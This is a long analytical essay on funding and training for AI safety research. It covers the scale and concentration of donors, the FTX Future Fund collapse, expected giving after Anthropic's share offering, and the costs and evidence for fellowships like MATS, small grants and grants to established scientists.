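| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast, for catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Manifund's estimate from the foundation's stated plans |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target from hiring material that Longview has since removed |
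| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit that includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A plan in an August job advertisement |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly recommendations from its main round |
| Jan Beckers's fund | No figure | About $10 million | His commitment spread over three to seven years |

The rows also overlap in places, because some of these funders give to one another or pay for the same projects.

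### The FTX Future Fund

One large pledge has already failed. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was among effective altruism's best-known supporters and donors. In February 2022 his foundation launched the Future Fund, which said it would give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. AI was one of several causes it supported, but even a modest share of $1 billion would have greatly increased funding for a field that had been receiving tens of millions.

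By August the fund had already given about $32 million to AI safety projects. Ought, a nonprofit, received $5 million to build Elicit, an AI research assistant. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, received $1.5 million for alignment theory, and ML Safety Scholars, a training programme for students, received $490,000. Some people changed their plans because of the money.

In early November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits from FTX, which couldn't repay them because much of the money had gone to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and said that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had committed to. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and he received a 25-year prison sentence.

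How grantees fared depended largely on when they were paid. People who had only been promised money did not get it. Many of those paid after about 11 August had to return the money, because American law lets a bankrupt company's administrators recover certain payments made in the 90 days before the filing. People paid in the spring had a better chance of keeping their grants, and many would already have spent them.

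Someone who left an engineering job in September 2022 on a one-year grant funded by FTX, paid quarterly, might have received one instalment by mid-November and spent most of it on rent. She would not receive the other three, and FTX's administrators might ask her to return the first. She would have neither her old salary nor enough research experience to compete for a permanent safety post.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited people who had lost FTX money to apply for its support, but the remaining funders could not replace all of the lost money, which contributed to the 2023 funding shortage. Some of those who had changed careers on FTX grants must have found other funding, while others went back to ordinary jobs. Nobody seems to have tracked them as a group, so the number who left the field is unknown.

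A large but unsteady donor can therefore leave a field worse off than a smaller, steadier donor would have. If FTX had never promised any money, the engineer could have kept her job until she found a safer way into the field.

### How a budget that stops growing hurts newcomers

Fraud ended the Future Fund almost overnight. A field can also become harder for newcomers without losing any money, if its budget grows quickly and then stops growing. This happened in American biomedical science after Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003.

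Universities responded by building laboratories and taking on more doctoral students and postdocs, as if the growth would continue. After 2003 the NIH budget barely rose, and inflation began to reduce its value. The new laboratories still needed grants and the new doctoral students were becoming independent scientists, so applications kept increasing. NIH funded about three in ten applications for research projects while its budget was doubling, but only about two in ten by 2006.

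Young scientists had the most trouble because they had to compete with established laboratories that already had staff and preliminary results. By then, scientists with doctorates were about 42 on average when they received their first major independent NIH grant. That age had been rising for decades, so the doubling didn't cause the problem, though it didn't solve it either.

Multi-year grants explain part of the squeeze. If a funder pays each grant in four equal yearly instalments, most of its budget in any year goes to grants from the previous three years, and it can spend only the remainder on new ones. If its budget doubles over five years, it grows by about 15% a year, and so does the money for new grants.

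When the budget stops growing, the funder can start new grants only as old ones end, and those old grants began when the budget was smaller. The amount available for new grants, and so for newcomers, therefore falls to 66% (1/1.149³) of the previous year's level, even though the funder hasn't cut its budget.

The drop is larger after faster growth. If the budget had been doubling every year, the money for new grants would fall to an eighth.

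Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown much faster than NIH's budget did. Private funders can avoid the accounting problem by setting aside the full cost of each grant when they approve it, but their grantees still face a similar problem. An organisation that hires on a two-year grant in 2026 will need a renewal in 2028, and so will many others that expanded at the same time. If total funding isn't growing by then, funders will have to choose between renewing existing jobs and paying for new people.

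### The expected money from Anthropic

Many people in the field expect Anthropic's founders and staff to be another source of growth before then. They now own shares worth more than all the giving described so far, and many have promised to give some of that wealth away.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the founders' pledge in a January 2026 essay. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that all seven founders have pledged 80% of their stakes, about 1.69 billion shares before the offering. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed draft documents for a public share offering. It published the documents in October and listed on 19 November.

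*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and at $87.64 on 23 November.

The founders' pledges are the largest sum, worth $112 billion at the sale price, but also the least certain. The listing documents describe them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled when they will give, how much or to whom. They may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares.

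Employees' giving is firmer, because staff pledge shares through a company programme and about half of them take part. Anthropic matches each pledged share with three more for longer-serving employees and one more for newer employees. Canelakes reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that staff had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. The matches come at a cost to other investors. In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg describes the non-cash expense that Anthropic disclosed to prospective shareholders.

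Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November price, into a Public Benefit Fund that it wholly owns. Anthropic can add more shares if its value rises far enough. But the fund has no timetable for paying out money, and AI safety research is one of many things it could support. Anthropic has talked about gifts to nonprofits and direct payments to specific groups of people, including efforts to help workers affected by AI.

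TechCrunch valued the fund, the employees' shares and the company's matches at $156 billion in total, at about $95 a share and without the founders' pledge. That total changes by about $1.6 billion for each dollar the share price moves. The price fell over the next two trading days, which reduced the total to about $144 billion by 23 November.

Very little of this money could yet have reached a researcher. Most employees are barred from selling their shares for up to 180 days after the offering. This lock-up would end in mid-May 2027, or earlier if the company's results meet the conditions for early release. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from before the listing, predicted that money would arrive in donor-advised funds around the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. These are charitable accounts from which donors can recommend grants later.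 No rule requires them to pay out a set amount each year, so the money can stay there long after the lock-up ends.

Anthropic itself has already committed money to several causes other than technical safety research. It pledged $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits, with the first $500,000 going to causes such as a food bank and a winter shelter. It has also committed $200 million to work on AI's effects on employment and $150 million to a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI. Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, has received $40 million this year. Anthropic does help fund technical safety research through the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million for research grants, but the backers haven't published how much each contributed.

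Even a small fraction of employees' pledges and matches would matter to AI safety. At $95 a share, they come to about $76 billion. One per cent of that is $760 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025.

But AI safety may not get even one per cent in any given year. Some employees will favour global health or animal welfare, and some already give to political campaigns. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, cites Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their wealth. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give modestly at first because they are busy, though he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

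People who remember 2022 have noticed the similarity. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, another forum post, says that effective altruists had only begun to discuss how sudden wealth was changing their movement when FTX collapsed.

Anthropic, though, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its employees earned their shares legitimately. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a biosecurity project, argues in Transformer's article that nobody would claw back the employees' gifts even if the whole AI industry crashed. That protects a nonprofit that has already received its money, but one that has hired people because it expects a donation next year could still be in trouble.

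### Does a career in the field depend on too few donors?

A researcher who loses a grant can usually look for another funder or employer, but this protects her little if the alternatives rely on the same fortune. Someone who moves from one nonprofit to another may still depend on Moskovitz and Tuna for her salary, and if their giving fell sharply, both employers could stop hiring at the same time.

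Suppose three funders could each support a researcher, and each has a 10% chance of stopping in any given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three stop in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three depend on the same share price, it could be as high as one in ten. At that rate, the chance of this happening at least once in five years is 41%.

The number of large donors is rising. Among the 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and about 54% of the expected 2026 total. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each participant's share and adding the squares. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, which is fewer than two for 2025 and about three for 2026. These figures are rough because of the overlaps, and the drop in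 concentration depends partly on the OpenAI Foundation and Longview paying out what Manifund expects.

Counting these donors also overstates how independent they are. When Anthropic announced its first big funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor. Moskovitz and Macroscopic's predecessor also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whose foundation funds some AI safety research. According to the Associated Press report, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. That removes one conflict of interest, but the value of the stake still depends on Anthropic's share price. The OpenAI Foundation depends on another AI company, and a crash could lower the value of both companies at once.

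Lewars (2026), who advises large donors, warns in *Most donors get risk wrong* that most of the effective altruism movement's funding would fall together if AI companies lost their value, just when each remaining dollar was worth most. Semiconductor and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value in July 2026. When Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares in the spring, so many chose to keep them that buyers couldn't get as many as they wanted. Keeping them had paid off by the time Lewars wrote, but it left the employees' future giving dependent on one company.

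The newer donors may also make similar decisions, even though there are many of them. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a forum post based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees, reports that most would rather find a fund manager they trust than assess charities themselves. Hundreds of donors could then follow the advice of a few people at Coefficient Giving or Longview. Having many donors would still protect researchers if one lost interest, but a manager's change of mind could affect all of their donors at once.

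Some organisations can't use this money directly. METR told Transformer that it doesn't accept donations from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Transformer expected Astralis to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving, but Manifund's account of its rules contradicts this. Such organisations could gain indirectly if Anthropic's staff funded other work and freed earlier donors to support them.

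Astralis and Beckers probably make funding more secure per dollar than the larger newcomers do, because their money doesn't come from AI companies or their staff. Beckers is a technology investor, though, so a crash could still shrink his fortune. Together, the two account for only about 6% of the expected 2026 total, which isn't nearly enough to replace Coefficient Giving.

Anthropic's staff could make their giving steadier by selling some shares when the lock-up ends and holding the proceeds in other investments. Lewars recommends this, and suggests that donors work out how much they can securely commit over two years. Donors who sell would miss further gains if Anthropic kept growing, so the field might get less money in total. But a nonprofit could offer someone a two-year contract without guessing what Anthropic's shares will be worth in the second year.

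## Do stipends and small grants bring new people into the field?

Donors fund newcomers mainly through fellowships and small grants. Fellowships get far more applicants than they have places, and most graduates of the best-known one go on to work in AI safety. It is hard to tell how many would have done so anyway, because the programmes haven't published what happened to the applicants they rejected.

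### Getting into MATS

MATS takes nearly three months to choose its fellows. For the programme that starts in January 2027, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists an application window of 18 August to 6 September, with offers in early to mid-November. MATS first asks for two answers of 200 to 600 words, a 20-minute reasoning test and the names of two referees. People who want to run experiments on models then take one or two tests of research judgement and programming, and the programming test alone lasts three to five hours. Those who pass apply to streams, each of which is a research agenda led by one or more mentors. The mentors often interview applicants or set them another test, then rank the ones they would like to work with. Applicants also rank the streams, and a matching procedure uses both sets of rankings to decide who gets offers.

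About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS programme, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of several years of application data. About 600 reached the last stage, roughly 120 (one applicant in 18) got offers, and another 63 went on a waiting list. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, a forum post with a calculator for deciding whether to apply, describes acceptance rates below 5% as very common in the field.

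The selection is also rather noisy. In the same analysis, a programming test predicted who would get in but not how mentors later rated them. All the information in the applications combined explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Some of this weakness in prediction is unavoidable, because mentors rated only the people who got in, and those people all had strong applications.

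Once admitted, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and usually see a research manager on MATS's staff weekly too. Mentors work in different ways. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a stream run by Anthropic staff, who pitch projects in the first week and let fellows try some before choosing. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, it is fairly common for fellows to spend two or three hours a week with a mentor.

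For winter 2027, MATS has raised its stipend from the autumn's $5,000 a month to $1,600 a week, an increase of about 39%, and kept the computing budget about the same.

About three quarters of fellows continue into an extension of six to twelve months, which requires a strong project and their mentor's endorsement. Under the autumn terms, the stipend then rises to $7,680 a month, again with $8,000 for computing, according to MATS. MATS (2026) estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of fellows' total time in the programme. A typical fellow therefore spends nine months or more there, which makes the programme closer to a junior research job than to a summer school.

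### The company fellowships

The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months and offered $3,850 a week to the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, or about $67,000 per fellow over the whole program. The weekly stipend is 2.4 times MATS's winter rate, although MATS also covers housing. Fellows also get around $15,000 a month for computing, and they work mainly with open-source models and publicly available services. Like MATS, Anthropic doesn't ask for a doctorate or experience in machine learning.

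More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. In its call for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic says that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship and that over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on safety. In an earlier job advertisement, it said that more than 80% of previous fellows had produced papers. Both figures may be right, since recent fellows have had less time to publish, but applicants who saw only the older one would have expected too high a publication rate.

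OpenAI's own programme is a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, either remotely or from a shared office in Berkeley, and are expected to produce a substantial piece of work such as a paper or a dataset (OpenAI, 2026). They get credits for using OpenAI's models and a monthly stipend, though OpenAI left the amount to the application form. They don't get access to its internal systems, so they can't study anything that OpenAI keeps inside the company.

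These programmes also serve as extended job interviews. A company sees a fellow's research for months before deciding whether to hire them, and the fellow learns what the company is like. Whether the field gains from this depends on what the fellow would have done instead, as with MATS.

### Small grants

A grant suits someone who can't move to Berkeley for three months, or who already knows what they want to work on. For years the obvious place to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which took applications all year. In a late 2024 defence of the fund, one of its managers estimated that supporting one person cost about $100,000 a year, so $1 million paid for ten person-years of work.

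The fund's manager wrote that more than two thirds of the fellows in a typical MATS cohort went on to apply to the fund, and that many or most of these applications were competitive. By then the fund was moving away from beginners, because structured programmes had begun to support them. It preferred people in mid-career and people with some training who could already do useful research.

The fund gave out $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, usually in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million, according to Manifund, and in August 2026 it closed. Its outgoing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to projects close to policy. A successor called the Transformative AI Fund started with about $0.9 million and one full-time employee. By 1 November it had not published any grants.

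BlueDot Impact, which began in 2022 as a provider of AI safety courses, has largely taken over this kind of funding. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving transferred its career transition programme to BlueDot, along with a grant to run it. BlueDot offers career transition grants of up to $200,000, which generally start at $20,000, and rapid grants of up to $20,000 for projects, events and travel. Applying for a rapid grant takes about 15 minutes, and the average wait for a decision is five days, much shorter than applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund waited in 2025.

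By 1 November BlueDot had listed 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them made in 2026. The number of grants isn't a reliable count of new researchers, because most of the grants can't have paid for anyone to leave a job and some of the money went to work on biosecurity. The average grant is about $7,200, which would support a person for less than four weeks at the Long-Term Future Fund's rate. At most 457 of the grants can have been for $20,000 or more, because 458 of that size would exceed the total. A small grant may still matter a great deal to someone who needs processors for a first experiment.

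Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, offers much larger career transition grants, of up to $500,000. It says it has supported 200 transitions.

### What became of the alumni

MATS's most quoted result is that 80% of the people who finished before 2025 now work in AI safety or security. The share given on its website has since changed to 75%, for everyone who finished before 2026. The later figure also includes more recent graduates, who have had less time to find work, so the drop doesn't show that graduates are doing worse.

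An outsider got a result similar to MATS's count of its own alumni. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected more than 600 profiles of participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that around 80% were still in AI safety. He called this result preliminary. He used AI tools to extract the data and had no formal definition of working in AI safety, so he judged each case by eye.

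Other programmes publish less. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, checked the public claims of 17 of them for *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). BlueDot claimed that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define the term or give the number of graduates. LASR Labs, a London research programme, published its 90% placement rate only in recruitment posts. Kairos, another training organisation, had just raised $50 million after what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people.

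Only two of the 17 programmes published the response rate for the surveys behind their claims, and none had published a comparison between participants and similar people who didn't take part. AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest programmes, was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two directors, suggested that the camp did so because it was having trouble raising money, while richer programmes had no need to. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Those investigations may explain why a large funder is confident in MATS, but other people can't use them to judge the programme.

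Programmes that look at their counterfactual effect do so by asking participants. In a MATS alumni survey from about two years ago, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and the figure does not separate "possibly" from "probably".

In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks that people this keen are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. This seems only partly right, because someone willing to work unpaid for three months with a good mentor may still badly need the mentor. The response does suggest that the stipend was not decisive for this group, and that money spent on mentoring and office space may have done more.

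A newer survey, from 2025, asked alumni how MATS had helped them. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, from the same unsigned analysis as the application figures, warns that the 123 respondents were probably more successful than most alumni. Alumni mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a reference from their mentor 21 times. Better skills make a researcher more useful to the field, but a stronger CV may only help her get a job that another candidate would otherwise have taken.

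### Comparing fellows with the people who just missed

Thomas-Walters proposes a better and fairly cheap way to test whether a programme brings people into AI safety. Programmes score their applicants, so they could compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be about equally able, so if many more of the first group are working in AI safety 18 months later, the programme is probably the reason. Researchers would not have to survey anyone, because jobs and publications are mostly public. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and researchers have used it to study early-career science grants and start-up accelerators. Thomas-Walters found no AI safety programme that had tried it.

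Noisy selection would make this easier to test. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who turned out strongest had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If the ratings are that unreliable, people on the waiting list are a fair comparison group for those who narrowly got a place.

Small sample sizes are a bigger problem. Suppose MATS compared the 63 people on its summer 2026 waiting list with the 63 lowest-ranked people who got offers, and found that 55% of the first group and 75% of the second were in the field. The 20-point gap would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Pooling five cohorts of that size would cut the margin to about 7 points, which is why Thomas-Walters wants programmes to combine their data.

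Some rejected applicants also apply again. According to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of those who applied for summer 2026 had applied before. Some near-misses will get into MATS on a later attempt or join another fellowship, so simply comparing them with accepted applicants would make MATS look less effective than it is. And since each stream ranks its own applicants, MATS has many cut-offs rather than one.

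A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs training camps, objected more basically that its courses take about 15 people but exist mostly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other twelve combined. You can't learn about those three by comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth. Thomas-Walters replied to a similar point from someone else that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have found a way in without the fellowship. She is right that a donor deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60 needs to know about the people at the margin, but the objection still holds for a donor deciding whether the programme should exist at all.

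Another commenter suggested going further and choosing one MATS cohort by lottery from the best applicants. Kidd disliked the idea. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters, and he said the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Mentors also choose their own fellows, and MATS can't make them accept someone else. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to applicants MATS has already rejected. ML4Good says it will aim to include a comparison for its next cohort.

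### What one more researcher costs

Until somebody runs such a study, a donor can at least work out how much depends on the answer. Suppose that a programme costs c per participant, that a share s of participants stay in the field, and that a share d of those who stay would not have entered without the programme. Then:

cost of one additional researcher = c / (s × d)

When MATS was raising money for its 2026 programmes, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. With 75% of alumni in the field, that comes to $54,400 for each person who stays. The cost of each new person brought into the field also depends on how many of those who stay would have entered it without MATS, which nobody has measured.

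Kidd's figure probably leaves out the extension. A six-month extension costs about $94,000 in stipend and computing at autumn 2026 rates. If three quarters of fellows take one, the average cost per participant rises from $40,800 to about $111,000. The table gives both figures.

| Share of those who stay who would not have entered anyway | Cost per additional researcher, main programme only | Cost with a six-month extension |
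|---|---|---|
| 100% | $54,000 | $148,000 |
| 80% | $68,000 | $186,000 |
| 50% | $109,000 | $297,000 |
| 25% | $218,000 | $594,000 |
| 10% | $544,000 | $1.5 million |

At 80%, the main programme adds a researcher for less than the Long-Term Future Fund used to spend supporting one for a year, which would be good value. At 10%, adding a researcher costs more than the largest transition grant from Halcyon Futures, and a donor might do better to approach a few experienced people directly. The second column of costs slightly overstates what MATS spends to add a researcher, because fellows in the extension are doing research as well as training.

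A study comparing MATS fellows with applicants who were narrowly rejected would replace the guess for d with an estimate. If 75% of fellows and 50% of the comparable rejected applicants were working in the field, MATS would be adding 25 researchers for every 100 fellows. In that case d would be one third (25 of the 75 fellows in the field), and each added researcher would cost about $163,000, excluding the extension.

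For comparison, Holton used a figure of $30,000 per new researcher when discussing the cost-effectiveness of AI Safety Camp, which has a much smaller budget. The camp has the same problem with d. Its outside assessors pointed out that it draws people who are already interested, some of whom may not have needed the camp.

The formula also ignores equally good applicants who may lose a job to a fellow. If half of the additional researchers displace such an applicant, and those applicants leave the field, every figure in the table doubles. Employers could say how often this happens, but none of the 17 programmes had published anything about it.

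Kidd's main defence of MATS is that it aims to get strong people into safety work sooner, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. By the same arithmetic, if all the fellows who stay would have entered anyway but MATS brings each of them in a year early, an added year of research costs $54,400, which is cheap. If it brings them in only three months early, an added year costs about $218,000. In the alumni survey, 10% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. That is a weaker effect than bringing everyone in a year early, though it measures when papers were published rather than when people entered the field.

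A few alumni also matter far more than the average. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, has said it would not exist without MATS. Apollo had 19 people on McAleese's 2025 list. Some of them would presumably have worked on safety elsewhere, and Hobbhahn can't be sure what he would have done otherwise, but one organisation like this could justify the cost of many fellows who made no difference.

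### Too few mentors, too few jobs

More money won't necessarily let MATS train more people well. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Kidd says strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows, and describes mentors as MATS's main clients. The mentors are volunteers, and the best of them want to work only with the best applicants.

MATS lacks people whose judgement about research is good enough to be worth passing on, and it can't produce them by raising the stipend. Mentors' hours are not really what's scarce. If every fellow got only the minimum of one hour a week for twelve weeks, the whole cohort would need 1,440 hours, or about 14 from each mentor. There is no shortage of volunteers either, since MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to be mentors.

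MATS can make better use of its existing mentors by spending donors' money on more research managers, who take over much of the routine work, such as following a project's progress and helping when a fellow gets stuck. Fellows also need less supervision by the time they reach the extension. Eventually some become mentors or build organisations that supply them. For example, some of MATS's mentors now come from Apollo, which a MATS alumnus founded. But this takes years, and a programme that doubles its intake needs more mentors immediately.

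Jobs may be even scarcer. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. McAleese counted about 1,100 people in the whole field in September 2025, so even if the field doubled in a year, it would have new jobs for only about half of them. This comparison is rough, because some people do several fellowships and McAleese's count is probably too low. Even so, it is hard to see where so many beginners will find work. Clay found that more than 10% of fellows did another fellowship after their first, perhaps because they needed more training or couldn't find a job.

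The high placement rates are less reassuring than they look, because most of the alumni they cover were looking for work when there were fewer graduates to compete with. Operations jobs are competitive too, and Kidd says that MATS hires about 2% of those who apply for its operations roles.

Some fellows create jobs as well as fill them. MATS says that 10% of its alumni have co-founded organisations or research teams, and in autumn 2026 it added a track for founders. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which offers $200,000 to $2 million to people starting AI safety organisations and much more to organisations that grow. If enough of these organisations succeed, this year's graduates may turn out to have been too few. But new organisations need experienced leaders, whom Żurek lists among the field's real shortages, along with mentors and grantmakers.

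Another answer is that employers benefit from having many graduates to choose from. A small nonprofit can do much less interviewing when applicants have already won a place on a selective fellowship and have several months of research to show. This helps employers choose better people for existing jobs, but it doesn't add people to the field. Thomas-Walters would like to see data on how long safety jobs stay vacant and how often employers have to advertise again. If junior posts fill within weeks while senior ones stay open for months, donors should probably stop paying for more junior places and spend the money on salaries for new posts.

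### Graduates who make AI more capable

Some trainees end up doing capabilities work, which means making AI systems more powerful. Teaching a physicist to train language models also makes her more attractive to the companies building them, whose salaries donors would struggle to match. If she joins a team working on the next model, the donor's money will have helped make AI more powerful rather than safer.

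A small minority of fellows seem to go into capabilities work instead of safety. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows in his data, around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. In MATS's own career data, about eight times as many alumni had safety jobs as capabilities jobs. Both counts depend on which jobs are classed as safety work, and safety research at a company can also improve its products, as happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

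Defenders of MATS reply that safety is by far the smaller field, so each person added to it counts for more. Suppose 90 graduates split eight to one between safety and capabilities. The 80 who go into safety enlarge a field of 1,100 by about 7%, while the other ten add less than 0.1% to the more than 11,000 staff whom Glass.ai found at four AI companies. Not all of those staff work on capabilities, but the difference is too large for this to matter much.

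The reply works if what counts is the balance between the two kinds of work. It is less convincing to someone who thinks the main danger is how fast AI advances, because ten able people may speed up a company's work by more than their share of its staff, and better safety research doesn't undo that. But the harm, like the benefit, depends on what people would have done without the programme. A programmer who joins OpenAI after MATS, but could have joined without it, has cost the donor a stipend and done little extra damage. It is worse if a physicist who would otherwise have stayed in physics takes the same job. She is also the kind of person the programmes most hope to reach, since the field would not have had her without them if she had gone into safety.

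## Can research grants move established scientists to AI safety?

Grants can probably get established scientists to work on AI safety problems that resemble what they already study. Moving them further looks expensive, judging by an economist's measurements of how American health researchers respond to money for new topics. Funders have kept trying, partly because professors bring things that new fellows can't, such as doctoral places, a research group and the experience to run it. Professors who moved into safety could ease the shortage of mentors, though they would first have to learn the subject.

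### What changing subject costs

A tenured cryptographer with four doctoral students might consider moving to alignment. She knows which problems in cryptography are open and which are hopeless, but she can't yet tell them apart in alignment. She would publish little for a year or two while she caught up, and reviewers of her next ordinary grant application would notice the gap. Her students are halfway through dissertations on cryptography and will look for jobs among cryptographers, so she would have to keep supervising the old subject while learning the new one. She would also lose some standing. Her recommendation letters help students get hired because cryptographers know her name, but alignment researchers may not know it.

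A grant can replace part of what an established scientist gives up by moving to AI safety. It can pay for processors, some relief from teaching and a postdoc who already knows machine learning, but it can't provide a reputation in the new field or a sense of which questions are worth asking. It also adds little to her income, because her university pays her salary and most of the grant goes to the research.

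Tenure protects an established scientist from losing her job if the new work fails. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academic researchers how hypothetical grants of varying size and length would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. A junior academic may therefore need a secure post more than a longer grant, which is one argument for new institutes that employ researchers, such as the Mathematical AI Safety Institute.

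A simple model shows who is likely to answer a call for proposals. Suppose that a grant is worth G to a scientist, that she has a probability p of winning it, and that applying takes work worth A. Changing her research by an amount d would cost her C(d) in time, papers and standing, but only if she wins. She applies if:

p × (G − C(d)) > A

Suppose a grant is worth £450,000 to an established scientist, her chance of winning it is 7.5%, and the application takes £5,000 worth of work. She applies only if changing direction would cost her less than about £383,000. Quadrupling her chance of winning raises that limit only to about £433,000. To attract scientists whose work is further from AI safety, the funder has to offer larger grants or make the move cheaper.

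### How much money moved health researchers

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates these costs for scientists who apply to the NIH. Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists think up themselves, but the agency also issues calls for work on narrow topics such as brain tumours in children. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) puts the money set aside for a typical such call at $2 million to $3 million.

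Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier publications were to the research a funding call asked for. He then looked at which scientists applied to which calls and how much money each call offered. If scientists often pass up a call that offers more money on an unfamiliar topic but apply to one that offers less on a familiar topic, their choices show how much money they would want for switching topics.

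A scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million to change research direction by 30%, a shift that is common in Myers's data. That is far more than the NIH awards through any of its usual grants. An earlier draft of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), expressed the result in standard deviations. Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers described as a small difference in practice, took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

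Scientists responded to larger budgets, but familiarity with the topic mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity to a call had an effect on applications roughly 100 times as large as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also checked whether winning a grant changed what scientists did. Winners tend to be better scientists than losers, so he compared people whose proposals had scored equally well but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

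These results don't rule out targeted calls. In the published version of the study, Myers found that they may attract more productive scientists, and that this may more than make up for the extra cost. The more cautious 2018 draft concluded that directed and undirected research had similar costs and benefits.

The $4 million figure may not carry over to AI safety. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, animals and technicians, while an economist or a mathematician needs mainly time. Machine learning researchers can often publish safety work at the conferences they already attend, so they can switch without leaving their peers. But many American health researchers depend on grants for part of their own salaries, so they ought to be unusually responsive to money. A mathematician with few research expenses has less reason to seek a grant. A move from pure mathematics to alignment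 could also be a much larger change of topic than those Myers observed.

Myers was surprised to find that almost no major science funder pays researchers simply to change focus, and he knew of no grant with that purpose. AI safety is ahead here because BlueDot and Halcyon Futures offer career transition grants, although these go to individuals rather than whole research groups.

### From Musk's donation to the recent calls

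The first large public call for AI safety research proposals came in 2015, after Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Nearly 300 teams applied, and the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 of them. Most winners were academic computer scientists who already worked on AI, but economists, lawyers and philosophers also won grants.

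OpenAI tried something similar in December 2023 with its Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme partly funded by Eric Schmidt. Superalignment was OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The company said applicants didn't need experience in alignment. It funded 50 of about 2,700 applications. Around half of the grants went to graduate students, so the programme was only partly an attempt to move established scientists. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team behind it.

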